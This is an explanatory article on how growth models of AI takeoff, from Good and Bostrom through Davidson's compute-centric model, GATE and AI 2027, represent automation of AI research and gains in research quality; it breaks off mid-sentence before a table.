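# How growth models of AI takeoff represent gains in intelligence quality beyond task automation

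## What a growth model of AI research contains, and what quality would add

Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI does AI research. Forecasters study it with growth models borrowed from the branch of economics that explains how research raises productivity. Such a model has one equation for how fast AI improves with a given amount of research effort, and another for how much research effort AI supplies once it has improved by a given amount. Together they form a feedback loop, and the forecast depends mostly on its strength.

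In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Parts of this loop now exist. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes staff who wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 handed whole files to coding agents. According to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. By the same figures, AI finished 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% in August.

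Software improvements feed back into AI research quickly because a laboratory can use a better AI model for research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Many growth models therefore hold computing hardware ("compute") fixed to study a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone.

This feedback is popularly called recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some writers apply the phrase to any feedback and others only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or that runs without people. Feedback can also fade. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue against Good that a machine that can do all the research need not set off an explosion if ideas become harder to find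 or some other input runs short. Researchers use the equations to calculate how much harder ideas would have to become, or how scarce the other input would have to be, to prevent one.

### The law of motion

Software efficiency, S, is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given AI performance has fallen since a reference date. If S is 8, a training run that took 8,000 chips at that date now takes 1,000. Multiplying S by the physical compute a laboratory trains on gives effective compute, a single measure of AI capability. If a laboratory doubles its chips and S also doubles, its effective compute quadruples.

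The standard equation for how S grows comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it reads:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dS/dt is the rate at which software efficiency rises and E is effective research labour, human and artificial together. The two exponents do different jobs, and they are easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

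growth rate of S = E^λ / S^β

Idea difficulty, β, measures how quickly further progress gets harder as S rises and researchers use up the easy gains. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can sustain. The parallel exponent, λ, measures how much research output rises when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the researchers to double its pace, since some of them duplicate each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the economists' nicknames for these effects, "fishing out" for β and "stepping on toes" for λ.

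If E never changes, the percentage growth rate of S always falls. The equation then makes S^β rise linearly with time. If β is 0.5, for example, S grows with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. For S to grow at a steady percentage rate, research labour must also grow, and S then grows λ/β times as fast as E. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If research labour doubles every year and S doubles every eight months, r is 1.5.

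Now let AI do all the research. A doubling of S lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to S. Write E = kS, where k is a constant, and substitute:

growth rate of S = k^λ × S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as S rises, and progress accelerates with no outside help; if β is larger, progress slows. The threshold is λ = β, or r = 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that published central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4, so they fall on both sides of the threshold.

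Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows both outcomes with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, then a little over 1, and the times add up to a finite total of 8 months, by which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The value of r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and about 1.7 in the explosion.

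Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to reach the infinity in the model. Physical limits, or the time that a training run takes, would slow growth first. The model can still describe the period before that slowdown, which could include a very large gain in capability.

### Automating part of the work

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Until then people do some of it, and the model needs a term for task automation, meaning the growing share f of research tasks that AI does. The simplest treatment is Amdahl's law, a bottleneck formula from computing that METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies to AI research.

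Suppose research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary and in fixed proportions, and a staff of L people spreads itself evenly over them. AI takes over the share f and works so fast that nobody ever waits for it. The staff now crowds into the remaining 1 − f of the tasks, so each of those gets L/(1−f) of human labour where it used to get L. Effective labour has risen by

speedup = 1/(1−f)

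Automating half the tasks (f = 0.5) gives a speedup of 2, automating 90% gives 10, and automating 99% gives 100, so going from 90% to 99% multiplies effective labour by ten. METR's note puts f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, a speedup of 1.33 to 2, but describes its parameter values as educated guesses. It also models f as rising along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, so better software automates more tasks, which frees people to work on the rest and leads to still better software.

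At f = 1 the formula divides by zero. By then the assumption that AI work takes no time has failed, and the amount of AI labour sets the limit. A fuller version keeps track of it. Let N be the number of AI copies and v the speed at which each one works, relative to a person. Then effective research labour is whichever of these is smaller:

E = L/(1−f) or E = N × v/f

A laboratory with 1,000 researchers might run a million AI copies that work at human speed. At f = 0.99, human labour limits E to the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, while AI labour would allow about a million. At f = 1, the human limit no longer applies and E rises to a million, a thousand times the original staff. The law of motion then discounts this increase for duplicated effort, so with λ at 0.5, a thousandfold rise in labour speeds up software progress about 32 times.

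### When one input cannot replace another

Taking the smaller of two numbers is a strong assumption, because it means a surplus of one kind of work can never make up for a shortage of another. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input to production can replace another.

If a laboratory uses researchers and compute in equal measure and doubles its researchers while its compute stays the same, the gain in output depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If every experiment needs exactly one researcher and one machine, the elasticity is zero and the new staff add nothing. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by a third, and no amount of hiring can double it. At an elasticity of 1, output rises by 41%, and every further doubling of staff adds another 41%. Above 1, the laboratory could eventually do without extra compute altogether. A fixed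 input therefore slows progress when the elasticity is 1 or more, but eventually blocks it when the elasticity is below 1.

The bottleneck formula applies when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero. If abundant automated work can partly make up for scarce human work, the ceiling is higher. In Tadepalli's model, the most that unlimited AI labour can achieve at a given f is 1/(1−f) raised to the power 1/(1−σ), where σ is the elasticity. At f = 0.9, this limit is 10 when σ is zero and 100 when σ is 0.5, so a modest change in σ, which nobody has measured well, can raise the limit tenfold.

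The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute matters at least as much, because a software explosion multiplies labour but not hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it in two ways. In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. An alternative model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave an elasticity near zero, in which case a shortage of compute would soon hold back automated researchers. The two results support opposite forecasts, and Whitfill and Wu stress how little data they had.

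Professional forecasters mostly assume something in between. METR's simpler model sets the elasticity at 1 and gives labour a small exponent; on its ranges, ten times the effective labour makes software progress between about 1.25 and 2.2 times as fast. In a separate note on productivity at Anthropic, METR (2026) guesses that overall research progress would double when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall AI progress would double if staff worked about 5 times as fast. These estimates are judgements and do not measure quite the same thing, but in all of them progress speeds up considerably less than labour increases.

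### Four ways to raise research output

AI can add to research output by covering more tasks, running in more copies, thinking faster or thinking better. The equations above have symbols for coverage (f), copies (N) and speed (v).

The number of copies could be very large. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. AI systems on a benchmark of research tasks used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, which they treat as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Forethought considers a less favourable starting point, in which AI needs thousands of seconds of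 thinking to match one second of an expert's, so ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

Doubling researchers' thinking speed has a similar effect to doubling the number of copies, but a larger one. Extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which the exponent λ accounts for. If every researcher thinks twice as fast, each step in a chain of reasoning also takes half as long, so the part of research that consists of thinking goes twice as fast. A careful model therefore puts speed, v, outside λ, though a model can represent speed either way.

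The model has no variable for better thinking. An AI's quality improves if it attempts the same tasks as before, with the same number of copies and at the same pace, but picks more informative experiments, notices when a promising result comes from a bug, and abandons a dead end after a day instead of a month. Suppose that in one laboratory AI does every research task as well as a median researcher, and in another it does every task better than the best researcher alive. Both laboratories have f = 1. If they also have equal hardware, numbers of copies and speed, E is the same for both, so the law of motion implies that they advance at the same rate from the same S, which is hard to believe.

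Quality enters the equations indirectly. A task counts as automated once AI does it well enough, so gains in quality raise f until the AI reaches that threshold, and further gains have no effect on f. S can also reflect quality, because a better training method may produce a smarter model from the same compute, but S feeds back into research only through the number of tasks covered and the number of copies running. The assumption E = kS makes this limited role for quality easy to miss. Chan and colleagues justify the assumption separately for two kinds of progress. If all progress consists of lower running costs, E is proportional to S because halving the cost doubles the number of copies. If all progress consists of smarter models, proportionality holds only if effective researchers increase in step with the gain, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Ord writes that models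 in which S stands for running efficiency describe a "labour explosion" and leave the intelligence explosion itself unmodelled.

How much this matters depends on whether quantity can replace quality in research. Tadepalli thinks the standard equation is implausible here, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. But many attempts at a problem, or one long attempt, often beat a single quick one, and Forethought points out that recent reasoning models improve a great deal when they think for longer. This works best when a good attempt is easy to recognise. In AI research, checking an attempt often means running an experiment, which uses compute. If compute is the scarce input, a million extra copies add little, but quality may matter most, because an AI that chooses better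 experiments gets more from the same compute.

The law of motion can be extended by letting E grow as S^θ instead of in proportion to S, where θ is the percentage rise in effective labour for each 1% rise in S. Progress then accelerates if θ × r > 1. With r at 0.8, progress slows if θ is 1 and accelerates if θ is 1.5. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect a value above 1: if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, smarter AI adds more effective labour than a proportional count implies. The value could also be below 1, if large gains in efficiency produce only slight gains in judgement. Cunningham and colleagues say that the link from AI capability to research progress depends on "the returns to intelligence", which they regard as poorly understood. METR names the same link as the most uncertain in the loop.

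Quality is hard to add to a growth model partly because intelligence has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and measured by those odds the same programs have improved exponentially. A modeller who adds quality has to choose a scale, and that choice determines whether a given advance looks steady or explosive.

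That leaves a modeller three options. One is to leave quality out, as METR's simpler model does deliberately. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, accepts that takeoff could then be faster than the model predicts. Another is to convert quality into coverage, copies or speed. Forethought counts a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This keeps the equation unchanged but requires a conversion rate between quality and quantity. The third is to give quality its own term. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) does this with a separate variable for research taste, the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments. By Kwa's count, this adds about six parameters, compared with eight in his entire model.

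## The first models counted automated tasks (2013 to early 2025)

The earliest attempts to formalise the intelligence explosion treated better thinking as central to it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's argument into a question about investment. An AI can use its cognitive work to make minds larger, faster or better designed, and the improved minds can then do more cognitive work. Whether this loop explodes depends on what Yudkowsky called "returns on cognitive reinvestment". In the law of motion, this return is roughly θ × r, where r describes how much improvement extra research produces and θ describes how much more research that improvement makes possible.

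Yudkowsky looked to the evolution of human brains, the falling price of computing and the record of chess programs for evidence about the return, and discussed at length why people disagree about what these histories show. He proposed that each side next write down its return curve formally, so that it could state which assumptions it thought history had refuted. This was a plan for later work and gave forecasters no numbers to use. MIRI (2013), the research institute that published the report, listed the subject among its open problems.

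In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a very large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. The growth equations represent speed as v and number as N, but have no symbol for quality. Bostrom suspected that adding more minds could not always substitute for quality, because one superior mind might solve some problems that no number of ordinary minds could.

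Bostrom also proposed that a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement, but neither quantity had an agreed unit. He illustrated differences in the quality of intelligence by comparing people with other animals. The comparison suggests that these differences can be enormous, but it gives no way to calculate how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

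### From compute to tasks

Bostrom had defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, instead estimated how long AI would take to go from readily automating a fifth of all cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them. He focused on this earlier period because he thought it was the subject of the larger disagreement. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that can do essentially every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Because his estimate ends at AGI, it leaves out most of what Bostrom meant by quality.

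Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the fraction of all earnings that people received for doing it in 2020, so the share of tasks is a share of pay. If 2% of the world's pay went to people for time spent proofreading, proofreading would count for 2%. AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year. Automating the task also requires running enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it.

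At each time step, Davidson's model starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which is S times the computing power per dollar times the dollars spent. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. His best guess is that training AI to do 20% of tasks would take about 10^32 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of compute) with 2020 software, and training it to do all of them would take 10^36. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23. The 10^36 figure builds on *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that estimated AI's compute needs partly from the human brain.

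The gap between 20% and 100% is therefore four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible because different kinds of evidence gave different estimates. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, for a total of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brain size gave about two. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, and a tenfold increase in brain size would add about 120 points if that relationship held. Intelligence quality, measured here by IQ, enters the model only as evidence about how much compute separates two levels of task coverage.

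Automation then feeds back into research on software and hardware, and into the economic growth that pays for chips. Davidson's formula has an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two-thirds, so a large surplus of AI labour can raise output above what the basic bottleneck formula allows. Output can rise to up to 8 times its original level at 50% automation, instead of 2, and up to 64 times at 75%, instead of 4. Research effort raises S. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of S, which puts r above the threshold of 1, at least until software approaches its limits.

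He calculated the length of takeoff in several stages:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment only, rough estimate | 8 |
| Rising human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| Best guess with AI automation added | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

Automation shortens the passage by a factor of about 2.5, and Davidson explains why with a toy calculation. Let x be the share of tasks still done by people, which has to fall from 0.8 to 0. Without help from AI, x falls at a steady rate and the passage takes 0.8 units of time. If research runs 1/x times as fast, as in the basic bottleneck formula, the passage takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units. Most of the time is saved near the end, when few tasks remain and automating each one speeds up research a lot.

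The median takeoff in the simulations was shorter than the best guess for two reasons. The simulations excluded combinations of assumptions implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, which narrowed the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. They also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

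### Why economists count tasks

Davidson adapted this treatment of automation from economics, where researchers use task models to explain how machines replace people in some tasks but not others. A power loom, for example, takes over weaving but not the design or sale of cloth. Economists who modelled the loom as a general increase in the quality of labour would lose this distinction and could not explain why the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck.

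The distinction matters because AI's abilities are uneven. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson argues that AI has an advantage on tasks that reward memory, offer plenty of training data, or have answers that are easy to check. It may therefore automate a fifth of all work long before it can do the rest. He also tried a model with a single scale of intelligence, which gave a takeoff of only six months to two years, but he objected that this model ignored the unevenness.

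Counting tasks also gives the modeller a share that runs from near 0 to 1, whereas nobody knows where a scale of intelligence ends or how far apart its points are. The share can also be estimated from economic data. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so AI that could do 20% of cognitive work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. Davidson compared this with estimates of the AI market at the time, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

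This counterpart is inexact. Davidson acknowledged that the share of tasks AI can do is hard to measure, that the economy keeps creating new tasks, and that automating one task may depend on automating related tasks. Revenue also depends on prices and on how fast customers adopt a product. Still, a forecaster can observe whether AI has taken over a given kind of work, whereas no one could observe Bostrom's recalcitrance.

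The method's weakness is how it treats work that AI does better than people. In the *Takeoff speeds report*'s example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI automates the task once it can write more than a billion "similarly productive" ones. An AI that wrote better emails could be counted as writing more of them, which may be a tolerable approximation for email. The approximation works less well for choosing a research direction, where one good choice may be worth more than a thousand mediocre ones.

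The bottleneck formula also ignores differences in ability among people, because it assumes that staff whose tasks AI has taken over are just as useful on the tasks that remain. The software engineer and blogger snewman objected that the last tasks to be automated may be the most sophisticated ones, which only senior researchers can do. In that case, most of the staff could not do the remaining work well, and automating 90% of the work would speed up research by much less than a factor of ten.

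### What still improves at 100%

Once AI does every task, the share f cannot rise further. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, output is then proportional to the number of AIs that the available compute can run, which grows with spending, hardware and S. In the full version, a shortage of equipment or of compute for experiments limits how much the extra AIs can achieve. Davidson also allows AI some advantages in research, such as faster thinking.

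In Bostrom's terms, then, the model includes collective and speed superintelligence. The closest candidate for quality superintelligence is S, because Davidson describes better software as an improvement in the "quality" of algorithms. But he defines a doubling of software as one that lets each unit of physical compute do twice as much. The extra effective compute lets AI do more tasks before full automation and lets the same hardware run more AIs afterwards. In a passage snewman quotes about whether software improvements alone could sustain an explosion, Davidson considers the efficiency of running "AGIs (of fixed ability)".

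A reader who worked at OpenAI raised this point in 2023, in a discussion under a post by snewman. The reader suspected that Davidson had underestimated how fast progress would be after full automation, because there are "different degrees of 100% automation" and a superintelligence doing all the research will get more done than an AGI doing all of it. The reader guessed that research would go about ten times faster when AGI arrived, and then a hundred or a thousand times faster as gains in quality took effect. The reader also said they would need to look at the model again before deciding whether the objection was right.

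In reply, snewman vaguely remembered Davidson counting one superintelligence as several AGIs, but was not sure. But snewman agreed that the model might underestimate progress if each doubling of software only doubled the number of AGIs per dollar, because one AI with an IQ of 300 could be worth a very large number of AIs with an IQ of 150.

Davidson's formula for output after full automation supports the objection, because it counts an AI far above human level the same as one that just reaches it. However, his report also gives a rate for trading ability against numbers, which may be what snewman had in mind. AI often performs better when it makes many attempts at a problem and keeps the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He therefore supposes that AI trained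 with a hundredth of the compute needed to train AGI might match AGI's output if it had a hundred times as much compute to run on.

In this example, a larger number of AIs makes up for missing ability. Davidson uses this substitution to show how AI could reach full automation sooner, and including it moves his best-guess date about five years earlier. If the same rate of substitution also held above the level of AGI, each doubling of S would double both the number of AIs and the contribution of each. Effective research labour would then grow as S², so θ would be 2, and progress would accelerate with r as low as 0.5, rather than only with r above 1 as in the original formula. Nobody has shown that the substitution continues that far, but the calculation suggests how much the omission could matter. Davidson's later work does count a smarter researcher as a number of ordinary ones.

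The omission matters less for the result Davidson emphasised, the time from 20% to 100%, than for his forecast of what comes afterwards. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks, within a year of AGI. His main reason was quantity, since by the time someone trains AGI there would be enough compute to run so many copies that the labour going into software research would rise more than tenfold. He added that these AIs would be superhuman in some areas and would not need sleep. These reasons support a forecast of very fast software progress, but concluding that the outcome is superintelligence also requires assuming that a large enough gain in effective compute makes AI much smarter, which the model does not represent.

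Epoch AI, a research group that had programmed Davidson's model, published a successor called GATE in March 2025. GATE describes the wider economy in more detail, and its simulated investors choose how much to spend on AI, whereas Davidson assumed how fast spending would grow. It models AI research in much the same way. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), both models use the method of *Bio Anchors* to set the compute required for AGI, divide research into many tasks, and set a gap in effective compute between automating 20% and 100% of them. The share of automated tasks, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments together determine how much research gets done.

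GATE therefore has the same ceiling. A system trained with a thousand times the effective compute needed for full automation does the same 100% of tasks as one trained with just enough. After full automation, research effort in the model can grow only through increases in the two kinds of compute and through software that uses them more efficiently.

### How later data moved the dates

Davidson's simulations gave a median date of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than *Bio Anchors*, and the presets in the interactive version of his model gave about 2040. Both dates soon looked late, mainly because effective compute grew much faster than he had assumed. John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, compared the model with Epoch AI's measurements and found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in the original. Astral Codex Ten's *What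 Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives a smaller discrepancy, 10.7-fold against 3.6-fold, and traces most of it to software (S). Cotra and Davidson had assumed that S grew by about 30% a year, but it was tripling.

Cotra based her estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other. Davidson knew of measurements in which software doubled every one to two years, but kept Cotra's slower rate as a conservative assumption. He noted that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

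Crox also changed the starting point, estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, this implied that full automation needed about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than the original best guess. Separately, the faster growth of compute moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the new starting point moved it from 2040 to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028. Crox's average over several scenarios was 2030.

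An eight-year shift therefore resulted from the 2.5% figure, which Crox called "hard to ground empirically". He inferred it from interviews with people in the field and from tests in which AI systems matched what researchers could do in half an hour to a few hours. Forecasters in 2025 still had to guess the share of automated tasks, although it is easier to observe than intelligence.

His central scenario has held up reasonably well so far. In it, AI can automate at least 10% of AI research by the end of 2025 and at least 20% by the end of 2026. Anthropic's figure for work that AI finished with only high-level supervision was 26% in August 2026, though Crox meant tasks that AI could readily take over and Anthropic was describing work at one company. The scenario reaches 50% by the end of 2027. AI capabilities grow more in the two years around full automation than in the previous decade, and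 about three-quarters of that growth comes in the year after AI takes over the last task.

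## AI 2027: levels of research skill above the best humans (April 2025)

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published it in April 2025 with several supporting forecasts. In the one on takeoff, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to describe how AI keeps improving as a researcher after it can do every research task, which is where the share f in Davidson's model and GATE reaches its ceiling. They replaced the share of tasks with four levels:

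- A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder. On 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, and each copy finishes tasks 30 times as fast.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for all of AI research, including choosing experiments and interpreting them.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher.
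- Artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human professional at every cognitive task.

The definition of "vastly better" uses the spread of ability among people. Measured in doublings, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, which is two doublings, the AI's work is four doublings above the best researcher's, or worth 16 times as much. The required number of copies and speed are the same as for a superhuman AI researcher, so the two levels differ only in quality.

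### Dividing human years by a multiplier

For each gap between levels, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years a fixed human staff would need to cross it without AI help or extra hardware. They then divided that estimate by a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up software research compared with people working alone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland explained that division works because the multiplier compares AI with people who face the same remaining problems. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas therefore enters only through the human-only years, which play the same role as β in the law of motion.

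The forecast takes the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027 as given. Its median estimates are:

| Level | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to next level | Calendar years to next level | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 0.3 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 | November 2027 |
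| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | | April 2028 |

The second gap shows how the calculation works. Research goes 25 times as fast as people could manage at the start of the gap and 250 times as fast at the end, and the multiplier rises exponentially in between. If x is the share of the gap already crossed, the multiplier is 25 × 10^x, and the crossing takes

19 × ∫ dx / (25 × 10^x) = (19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years

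or about three and a half months. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the same gap would take nine months and the next one almost four years. On the median figures, then, AI that kept improving its own software without getting any better at research than the best human would need about four and a half years to go from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. With the rising multiplier it needs less than six months.

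The 80% ranges are very wide, from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Three of them answered for the second gap, and together they expected fewer human-only years (11.5) but more calendar time (about a year). Their answers imply an average multiplier of about 12, compared with 64 in the calculation above, so they seem to disagree with Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly about how much AI would speed up research.

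### How long people would need

AI 2027 guesses the length of the first gap, from coding to all of research, by considering several cases. It gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, the missing skills might need only new training environments, which would take about two years. They might instead need environments that use much more compute or a scientific advance such as learning from less data, either of which would take about five years.

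For the second gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of an AI researcher's work by a fixed amount. They estimated that building an AI that matches the company's median researcher would take a total effort equal to about ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and guessed that matching the best would take five more. Going from 10 to 15 multiplies total effort by 1.5. The second gap is twice as large in doublings, so total effort has to grow by 1.5², from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years at that pace. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the second gap would take 60. The last gap is about one and a half times the size of the second in doublings, which gives 80 years on these round numbers and a median of 95 in their simulation.

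These figures imply a very strong feedback loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a 1.5-fold increase in effort, or about 0.6 doublings, produces a fivefold speedup, or 2.3 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yields about four doublings of research ability. They call this ratio r and compare it with Davidson's latest estimate of 1.2. But because their ratio counts doublings of research ability rather than of S, it corresponds to θ × r in the notation used here.

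AI 2027 argues for a higher value than Davidson's. He mainly measured how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old system. The extra compute the old algorithm would need to match the new system might be far larger, or infinite. AI 2027's example is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubled his estimate to allow for such gains, which AI 2027 considers too little. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't supply a number. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the forecast's ratio as "crudely estimated", since it was derived by working backwards from the guess about the first gap. The successor model it introduces estimates research taste separately and has a slower median takeoff.

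### The survey behind the multipliers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person, compared with everyone being as good as its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, above the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, the median was 3.25.

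AI 2027 estimated the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 without using this survey. It listed ways in which nearly free coding would help (concentrating compute on the most urgent project, running smaller experiments, catching bugs before they waste a run), guessed a factor for each, and multiplied the factors together. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which AI 2027 set aside because it seemed too high. It acknowledged that this result was also a reason to suspect that 5 was too high.

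They built up the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier of 25 in steps instead:

- Staff who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them working at 60% of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to a guess of 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth, so research goes about 7 times as fast. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)
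- Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3.
- Raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by 2.5. This is the square root of 6.25, because a real company already has a mixture of abilities and so gets only part of the benefit.
- The workers are copies of one another and share blind spots, which roughly halves the total and leaves 26.

A second calculation gave 24. It started from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated the overall speedup at a company with 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast. Their estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled that, because about half of normal progress comes from growing compute, and multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality. They found the agreement between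 the two calculations surprising. That agreement supports the estimate for numbers and speed, but both calculations take the quality factor from the same eight people.

For skill levels above the best human, the forecast depends even more on the survey. A superintelligent AI researcher is two median-to-best gaps above the best human, so its multiplier is 25 × 3.25², or about 250. Squaring the gap also squares any error in it. If the best researchers' taste were worth twice the median's, the multiplier would be 100, and if it were worth ten times the median's, 2,500. For superintelligence, the same method would have raised the multiplier another 18-fold, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 8-fold because they expected returns to fall.

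AI 2027 also had to argue that so much room for improvement exists. Research taste among people seems to have a long upper tail that doesn't level off near the top, and it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were close to the best possible. The paper speculated that a thousand or a million Earths would produce someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researcher, who would need a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress. Because AI designs vary more than human brains do, it expected the limit for AI to be higher still, at a thousand times or more. It conveyed the uncertainty of these estimates by comparing them to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

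### Running the best of T experiments

Lifland had tried a more mechanical way to represent research taste in early 2024. His draft simulation, described in *Pseudocode for the model*, contains a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, which differ in how long they take to design, program, run and analyze, and in how much they would improve software efficiency. Whenever a research team is free, it draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the most improvement per unit of working time. T is the team's research taste, so a team with T = 1 simply runs a random experiment.

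This gives quality a meaning that doesn't depend on comparing people. It also makes the value of quality depend on how unequal the experiments are. If they were all equally good, taste would be worth nothing. The table shows the expected value of the chosen experiment, as a multiple of the average, for four distributions of value:

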